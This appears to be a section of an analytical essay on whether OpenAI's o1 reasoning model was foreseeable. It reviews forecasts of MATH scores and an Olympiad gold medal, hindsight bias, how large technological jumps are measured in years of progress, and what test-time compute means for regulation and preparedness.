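The methods weren't fully independent, because most of them depended on telling good reasoning from bad. Suppose there was a 50% chance that this problem would make them all fail, and that otherwise each had a 20% chance of success. Each method would still have a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeded would fall to 45%. Huang and colleagues and Dziri and colleagues reported failures that were good reasons to take this shared obstacle seriously. Even so, a forecaster with these beliefs would have considered a large gain from some form of longer reasoning more than four times as likely as a gain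 from any particular method.

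## What numerical forecasts said, and what a better one could have said

The best-known forecasting questions from before o1 were about test scores and contest results and didn't mention reasoning models. A system could achieve those scores and results by any method the rules allowed.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts through the platform Hypermind. One question asked for the highest accuracy that any system would credibly claim on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The record at the time was 6.9%.

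| Deadline | Forecast made in August 2021 | Best score by then | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Minerva, with voting |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | A model based on GPT-4, with voting |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% | Ordinary language models |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | o1 |

The first three misses did not involve reasoning models. Minerva came out on the day of the first deadline, and even without voting it scored 33.6%, far above the forecast. With voting, it came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early. The GPT-4 model passed that forecast in May 2023, and o1 later exceeded it by a wider margin.

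The forecasters had some excuses, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each yearly forecast and Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which could enter any range it liked. Its forecast for 2026 gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that anyone expected more than 50% by 2025. In the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) said that progress had been much faster than predicted.

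A better forecast was possible even in 2021. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, so the low record was weak evidence of how hard the test would be for a system designed for it. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested checking how quickly scores had risen on other new tests. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

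Forecasts improved once people had seen Minerva. Steinhardt published forecasts in July 2022, and Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the 2023 result fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH. His median for 2024 was 80.7%, with a 5% chance of more than 97.5%. By August 2023, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 88.9% for 2024, with about a 15% chance of a score above 95%. Barnett (2021), in a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked for the best result before 2025. The question resolved at 94.8%, o1's score with a single attempt.

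So o1's score on MATH was high but not shocking by the standards of either forecast, although neither covered how a model would reach it. The rules also affected which results counted as progress. OpenAI's 2023 verifier had reached 78.2%, but the result didn't count for Steinhardt's question because of the data used to train the verifier. People also disagreed about whether to count GPT-4's 84% with Python, since human contestants can't use calculators.

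### The tournament of 2022

The largest set of relevant forecasts comes from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

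| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were even lower. They gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, because they had not expected Minerva. The AI experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time. By the end of the tournament, the experts' median for 2024 was 80%.

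Ordinary scaling explains much of the error on the first two questions. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and o1-preview later scored only about four points higher than GPT-4o. On MATH, most of the record's rise from 50% to its eventual level came before o1. Ordinary scaling doesn't explain the Olympiad result in the same way, because reasoning models won the gold.

The superforecasters' disadvantage was specific to AI. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Excessive caution about technology in general doesn't explain these results, because both groups expected faster progress than occurred in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making hydrogen with renewable electricity.

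### The Olympiad odds

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad must write full proofs for six problems. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, whom Jones thanked in the Hex paper, discussed the contest with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their probabilities that an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's was 8% and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%.

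Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16% and worked out what each result would say about their judgment. A gold medal would be twice as likely under Yudkowsky's odds as under Christiano's:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

A failure would favor Christiano by a factor of only 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.1. Someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, if this one question was a fair test of their views. It probably wasn't much of a test, since both had thought about it only briefly. Both also expected failure, so Yudkowsky's win doesn't mean he foresaw the result.

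A play-money market on the question had higher odds, at 58% before one trader pushed them down to 40%. Early prices in such a market can depend on very few people, but these show that some people considered an AI gold medal possible in early 2022.

In July 2024, two months before o1, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal score. They needed the problems translated into formal language and took days to solve some of them, according to Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). This was close to the route Christiano had considered most likely. In a later comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said he had mainly worried about a formal theorem prover such as GPT-f getting a lucky set of problems. He also wrote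 that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the International Math Olympiad, the threshold for gold. Both used language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's was an experimental reasoning model that worked within the contest's two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, according to a post by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. A comment on the original bet reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

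Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which his rule usually identified as number 6. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) reports that both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. He was therefore too doubtful about a medal, but his doubts about the hardest problems proved correct for the period of the bet.

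They held up for only one more year. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

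### Forecasts made after o1

People predicted the next year's progress much better once they knew about reasoning models. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. The starting scores below include the results of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, where available.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
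| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The worst of the four percentage forecasts was off by 20 points, while the Hypermind forecasters were off by almost 38 over a slightly shorter period. But the two groups aren't really comparable. Most people in the later survey followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. They could also extrapolate from a recent trend, which the 2021 forecasters couldn't do.

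Even this group underestimated the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Knowing the method helped more with predicting test scores than with predicting how much people would pay for the models.

### Why looking back is difficult

Anyone who now estimates what the chances of o1 were in 2022 or 2023 already knows the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes such estimates. People in his experiment read about a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Those who weren't told how the war ended gave a British victory about 34% on average. A second group, who were told that the British had won, gave it 57%. A third group, who were told that the Gurkhas had won, gave a Gurkha victory 38%,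 compared with 21% among people who weren't told an outcome.

Everyone had read the same account, but people found an ending more predictable if they had been told it had happened. In a follow-up experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and the bias remained.

A backward-looking forecast can limit the damage in three ways:

1. Choose a date and ignore everything published later. At the end of 2023, this rules out Havrilla and colleagues' disappointing experiments, Aschenbrenner's essay and everything Brown said after o1's release. At the end of 2022, it also rules out OpenAI's step-grading verifier and the studies of failed self-correction.
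2. List the other things that could have happened, including "something else."
3. Give every outcome a probability, and make the total 100%. Raising the chance of the known winner then means lowering the chance of a specific rival, which requires a reason.

### A forecast for the end of 2022 and of 2023

The probabilities in the next two tables are the author's illustrations, and nobody recorded them at the time. Another reader of the same evidence could defend quite different numbers.

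The method has the clearest rivals. If reasoning at length was going to bring large gains, which approach would deliver them first?

| Approach | End of 2022 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling many answers, then voting or using a verifier | 35% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought | 25% | 40% |
| A search or agent program written by people | 15% | 20% |
| Better prompts, or more solutions written by people | 15% | 5% |
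| Something else, such as reasoning in hidden states | 10% | 15% |

Sampling gets the highest probability at the end of 2022 because AlphaCode and Minerva had just used it to produce the most impressive results. STaR and DeepMind's outcome-based training supported reinforcement learning, but only on fairly easy problems. The failures that Dziri et al. and Huang et al. reported in 2023 count against prompts and human-written solutions. OpenAI's researchers had also called reinforcement learning the natural next step for their verifier. But self-training added only about six points on MATH in December 2023, which is a good reason to keep the probability of reinforcement learning below 50%.

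The second table covers all five claims. Each probability assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | What would have to happen | End of 2022 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Reasoning at length brings language models large gains by the end of 2030 | 75% | 85% |
| Method | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought delivers them first | 25% | 40% |
| Date | The public can use such a model by September 12, 2024 | 20% | 30% |
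| Size | It scores at least 90% on MATH | 30% | 55% |
| Breadth | It improves clearly on most tests outside mathematics and code | 40% | 40% |

**Direction.** By the end of 2022, the results from game search, written steps and repeated sampling all supported this claim. The main doubt was whether a model could recognize good reasoning without an answer key. The failures published in 2023 strengthened this doubt, but the theorems about written steps and the estimates of gains possible after training with little extra compute outweighed them.

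**Date.** At the end of 2022, the deadline was 1.7 years away. If the model was equally likely to arrive at any time in the eight years from 2023 to 2030, the chance of meeting the deadline was 1.7 / 8, or about 20%. A year later, only 0.7 of the remaining seven years fell before the deadline, so without any news the chance should have dropped to 10%. Raising it to 30% instead would have required strong evidence that somebody was close. Brown's move to OpenAI, Google DeepMind's stated plans and the Q* reports provided some evidence, though the Q* reports described only grade-school mathematics.

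**Size.** To predict a score from an exchange rate, a forecaster has to convert extra thinking into extra training, and then extra training into accuracy. At the Hex rate, 100 times as much test-time compute is worth about 50 times as much training. Minerva gives a rough idea of what that could do on MATH. With voting, its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 50.3% when the model became about nine times larger. Since accuracy can't pass 100%, it is safer to extend the odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p), than the percentage. Minerva's odds rose from 0.77 to 1.01, which works out to a factor of 1.34 for each tenfold increase in training. A 50-fold increase is 1.7 such steps:

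1.01 × 1.34^1.7 = 1.66,

or an accuracy of about 62%. Ordinary progress passed that figure within five months.

At the end of 2023, a forecaster could have started from Steinhardt's breakdown of the rise from Minerva's 50.3% to the GPT-4 model's 69.6%. He guessed that about 11 points came from a larger model, more data and a better balance between the two. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at very roughly ten times Minerva's. If the extra compute accounts for those 11 points, a tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.57. Epoch AI's rule of thumb suggested that adjustable thinking might help as much as one tenfold increase in training compute, which would raise the score from 69.6% to 78%. Two such increases would raise it to 85%.

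o1 scored 94.8%, and it did so without voting. The same calculation does far worse on the AIME, where it turns GPT-4o's 9.3% into 14%, while o1 reached 74.4%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning evidently helped with contest mathematics much more than a tenfold increase in ordinary training would have. An exchange rate measured on other tasks couldn't reveal this.

The crowd forecasts were closer on MATH because they extrapolated from the record, which included gains from methods that nobody had predicted individually. The 30% and 55% in the table are therefore based more on those forecasts than on the exchange rate. Both figures are somewhat higher than the record alone would justify, because they are conditional on a reasoning model existing.

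**Breadth.** The evidence hardly changed between the two dates. Outside mathematics, chain of thought had helped on some tests but not others. In 2023 GPT-4 improved on a wide range of exams, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically useful tasks to have answers a program could easily check. Epoch AI later found that only about 10% of tests showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, which suggests that 40% was too low, at least for questions with definite answers.

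Multiplying the first three rows gives the chance of a public model like o1 by the day OpenAI announced it:

- end of 2022: 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 4%
- end of 2023: 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 10%

With size and breadth included, these fall to about 0.5% and 2%.

Hindsight may have inflated these figures. In Fischhoff's experiment, hearing that the Gurkhas had won raised the probability people gave that outcome by 17 points. If knowing about o1 had the same effect on the 40% estimate for its method, the unbiased estimate would be 23%, and the chance at the end of 2023 would fall from 10% to about 6%. The same correction would lower the 85% estimate for direction to 68%, so a forecaster could still have considered longer reasoning a good bet.

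## Whether a foreseeable advance can still be a discontinuity

Whether o1 departed from the trend depends on test results before and after it, and is a separate question from whether people had reason to expect it. People often confuse the two. Some call an advance a discontinuity because it surprised them, while others deny that it was one because they can point to similar earlier work.

### Measuring a jump in years

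A discontinuity is a jump well above what the previous trend would have delivered by that date. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a team including Kokotajlo extended until 2020, measures such jumps in years of progress at the old rate:

size = (new record − old record) / old yearly rate − years since the old record.

Until 1919, ocean liners held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Their best average speed rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or 0.22 knots per year. Then Alcock and Brown made the first nonstop flight across, in a converted bomber that averaged 106 knots. The 80-knot gain equaled 361 years of progress at the liners' rate. It came just under ten years after the 1909 record, so the flight was a discontinuity of 351 years.

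That figure assumes liners would have gained the same number of knots each year. If their speed had instead kept growing by the same percentage, the flight would have been only about 101 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges that extending a trend takes judgment.

The researchers call a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They found at least one jump of 10 years or more in 20 of the 38 trends they examined. Ten events produced a jump of over 100 years that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Jumps that large and clear made up about 1.4% of new data points. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the team looked for trends with jumps.

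### Expected or not, smooth or not

Progress in particle accelerators was both expected and smooth. Physicists have a good idea of what each new accelerator will achieve, because they design it for a target energy and then spend years building it. AI Impacts found no jump in accelerator energies that was even ten years ahead of the past trend.

The transatlantic flight was expected but abrupt. A British newspaper had offered a prize for it in 1913, and several teams were competing by 1919. Airplanes had been improving for 16 years, but they couldn't break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could carry enough fuel for the trip. By then they were about four times as fast as ships.

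AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012, was unexpected but fairly close to the earlier trend. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano says that prototypes such as AlexNet rapidly changed people's views. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken about four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. Two earlier contests are a poor basis for a trend, but AI Impacts also concluded that the jump was equal to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

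Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, improved abruptly and unexpectedly in the 1980s. For 75 years the highest known working temperature had risen by about 0.4 kelvin per year, and physicists generally thought theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 they found another that worked at 93, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. A forecaster in 1985 had little reason to expect either discovery, but by early 1987 the second was less surprising because laboratories were already testing similar ceramics. An advance can therefore be unexpected at one date and expected at a later one, as reasoning models were.

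### Precursors and hindsight

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of 2021 arguing about whether AI would produce abrupt changes. Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly weaker one. The weaker system would already be very valuable, so companies would have a strong reason to build it as soon as they could, and the effects would arrive in stages.

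In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange, Yudkowsky replied that people can always find precursors afterward, and that anyone can draw a straight line through past results "once they know which graph to draw." He noted that an almost-critical nuclear reactor existed only about an hour before the first critical one, and that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with few new ideas compared with earlier AI. A system with 95% of the necessary technology may therefore have far less than 95% of the effect.

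Christiano answered that the earlier system had to be able to do practically the same thing, not just have most of the same components. He also challenged Yudkowsky to name in advance some measures that would jump, and offered to bet on the results. The Olympiad odds came from the comments on the transcript and were one of the few predictions on which the two clearly differed.

They disagreed about Go as well. In their discussion with Cotra, Christiano estimated that programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points per year. DeepMind's strongest program of 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At that rate, it had made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings that were probably too high, Christiano's best guess was ten years. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen a measure in hindsight to make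 the result look predictable, but Christiano's graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

Christiano attributed much of the jump to a lack of earlier investment in the problem, which individual programmers had worked on before a large company took it over. He expected such jumps to become rarer as more money went into a technology.

Reasoning models are a useful test of these arguments. *STaR* used a method similar to o1's, but its model failed on most school problems, so it is a precursor only in the sense that Yudkowsky considered too easy to satisfy. Methods that sampled many answers meet Christiano's stricter standard in some areas. AlphaCode's estimated programming rating was close to o1-preview's, and OpenAI's 2023 verifier helped a model solve 78.2% of a sample of MATH problems. But these systems were specialized and used far more attempts per problem. No earlier model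 combined their strengths in a general system that worked through a problem in one attempt.

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's explanations for jumps also both fit o1. In 2022 most spending on language models went to pretraining, and reinforcement learning on chains of thought was limited to small experiments. Christiano would expect such a neglected technique to improve quickly once a company spent heavily on it. Yudkowsky had said that major inventions often begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field. o1 is therefore weak evidence about which of them is right about AI in general.

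*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) explains how progress can look both smooth and abrupt in the same models. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text on average, falls predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80% right.

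Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. Raising its reliability from 80% to 90% per step increases its success rate from 1% to only 12%, but raising its reliability from 90% to 99% increases its success rate to 82%. A plot of solved problems would therefore show a jump even if the reliability of each step had improved steadily.

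### How far ahead of the trend was o1?

The table applies AI Impacts' formula to several measures of o1's progress. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p).

| Measure | Change | Earlier rate per year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH record, percentage points | 69.6% to 94.8% | 21 points | 0 |
| MATH record, log-odds | 0.83 to 2.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
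| Epoch Capabilities Index | 136.6 (o1-mini) to 142.7 (o1) | 8 points | 0.5 |
| Equivalent training compute | Tenfold | Fivefold | 1 |
| AIME, percentage points | 9.3% to 74.4% | 5.4 points | 12 |
| AIME, log-odds | −2.28 to 1.07 | 1.03 | 3 |

These calculations are rough, and some of the earlier trends are very short. The MATH rate comes from only two results, Minerva's in June 2022 and the GPT-4 model's in May 2023, both with voting. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests, but the comparison here is between two reasoning models, so it leaves out any jump o1-mini had already made. The tenfold compute-equivalent gain is Epoch AI's central estimate, and its range of 1 to 100 would put o1 anywhere from slightly behind the trend to about two and a half years ahead. Forethought cites the estimate that pretraining compute had been growing about fivefold per year.

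The AIME figures depend on the assumption that GPT-4 would have scored 3% when it came out in March 2023, 14 months before GPT-4o. If it would have scored zero, o1 was still almost 8 years ahead in percentage points. The log-odds figure of three years is more believable, because scores that start near zero usually rise slowly at first and then faster, so a straight line is a poor way to extend them.

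Only one of the six results passes the ten-year threshold, and it comes from the least convincing way of extending a trend. But AI Impacts chose that threshold for trends in things like ships and buildings, where a decade often brought little change. GPT-3 was four years old when OpenAI announced o1. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so being a year ahead is important, even though it would be barely noticeable in a record of ship sizes.

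Forecasters had been using MATH since 2021, so nobody chose it afterward to make o1 look ordinary. OpenAI chose to feature AIME in its announcement, and companies tend to advertise tests on which a new product does well. Yudkowsky's warning about choosing graphs in hindsight therefore applies to claims of a jump as well as to claims of smooth progress. The effect of reasoning also varied greatly between tests. Epoch AI found that reasoning models far exceeded the earlier trend on a mock AIME but showed little improvement at writing fiction.

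Whether the advance looks like a discontinuity also depends on which dates are plotted. Among models that people could use, AIME accuracy rose from 9.3% to 44.6% in September 2024 and to 74.4% in December. OpenAI had already published the higher score in September, so a chart of announcements shows one large step instead of two smaller ones. A chart with one point per year would show the same total gain for 2024, but not whether it came in a day or over 12 months.

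Progress inside OpenAI may have been more gradual still. Brown dates the first conclusive results to 10 or 11 months before the announcement. If accuracy on AIME rose steadily from GPT-4o's level to o1's over ten months, it rose by about 6.5 points per month. The researchers would have seen no single jump, although progress would have been more than 14 times as fast as the earlier rate in the table. Outsiders don't know whether accuracy rose this steadily. In 2021 Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful, and he expected the size of each public step to depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release a model.

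The pace of progress also increased around this time. Epoch AI reports that the record score on its index has risen by 14 points per year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In its longer series, which it warns is very uncertain before 2023, the rate rose from about 8 points per year to 15 in April 2024. That was five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so the release can't have caused the change. Epoch AI says only that the timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The research group METR measures the length of task, in skilled human time, that AI can complete half the time. Growth in this length sped up by 40% in October 2024. METR originally estimated that the length doubled every seven months, but by 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration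 in three of the four measures it examined. Progress can speed up without a jump, as it did with land speed records. They went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to 164 around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress relative to a straight line through the whole record.

### The same trend with different consequences

In February 2025, Ord argued that reasoning models partly continued the old trend, because test-time compute can stand in for training compute. The Forethought paper gives a rule of thumb for comparing them, in orders of magnitude:

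effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in test-time compute.

By this rule, making a model think 100 times longer improves its performance about as much as giving it 25 times as much training. Someone who cared only about how capable the best models were could treat o1 as the next step on the same curve.

Ord thought this would be a mistake, because it matters who pays for the compute and when. A company that has finished training a model can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies at once. If each copy needs 100 times as much test-time compute, the company can run only 1% as many, so a new model will have less effect on the world in its first days. The first AI system to match people at some job might even cost more than the people do. Governments would then have some time to study such systems before companies could use them widely.

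The change also weakens rules based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. A model trained with 10^24 operations falls below it. But if the operator increases test-time compute by four orders of magnitude, the formula gives

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8,

so the model could perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, 60 times the threshold. Many methods stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase, but Ord expected laboratories to keep extending that range. A regulator could add test-time compute to the threshold, but the rule would then depend on how people use a model and not just on the model itself.

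Stolen or openly published models would also become less valuable, because whoever ran them would still have to pay for the compute they use to reason. Ord's argument depends on companies using the extra compute mainly to answer users' questions. They could instead use it to produce better training data, in a loop like AlphaGo Zero's. That might restart the growth of pretraining or lead to much faster improvement. The same rise in test scores could therefore call for very different policies, depending on how companies use the compute.

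### What this means for preparation

When people expect an advance and it arrives smoothly, the published trend gives everyone a warning. Governments can tighten safety requirements in stages as test scores rise, and correct mistakes along the way because each step is small.

People have to plan for an expected but abrupt advance before the record shows any change. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Anyone who expected such missiles could have predicted a jump of roughly that size, because a missile that coasts most of the way across has to average around 7,000 knots, and the record was 288. Progress in the range of rockets gave some clue about the date, unlike the crossing record. For reasoning models, a comparable early sign would have been the length of text over which a model could keep improving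 its answer. Aschenbrenner roughly estimated this length at a few hundred tokens for GPT-4, but his estimate appeared only in June 2024.

If an advance is unexpected but smooth, nobody can prepare for its particular cause, though there is usually time to respond. AlexNet, for example, changed researchers' plans long before image recognition affected most people's lives. If an advance is both unexpected and abrupt, only general preparation is possible, such as keeping experts available to test a new model quickly and giving somebody the authority to delay its release.

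Some people may also expect an advance that surprises others. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit weight of explosive by an amount that would have taken about 7,000 years at the earlier rate of progress. The scientists who built them had worked toward this for years, but most of the public learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima. o1 was a much milder case. At the end of 2023, some of OpenAI's researchers had strong evidence that the method worked, while outsiders had good reasons to expect progress in this direction but little information about when it would come. A requirement to report major internal results to a regulator could have given a government most of a year's notice, whereas a rule that applied only to released models would have given none.

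Other methods that work in small experiments might be the next to improve suddenly, but treating each as a likely o1 would waste a lot of effort. DeepSeek, for example, tried tree search and step-by-step grading and abandoned both. Two features of training on chains of thought could have set it apart earlier. It worked better with more capable models, as when *STaR* worked with GPT-J but could not get started with GPT-2. It also cost little compared with pretraining, so a company could increase spending on it enormously without waiting for a larger data center.

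Researchers can look for the same features in other methods by testing them on models of several sizes. Reasoning in hidden states instead of words is a good candidate. A large improvement in that method would make AI more capable while removing the written steps that people use to supervise it, so it is worth testing even if it is less likely to succeed than the alternatives.
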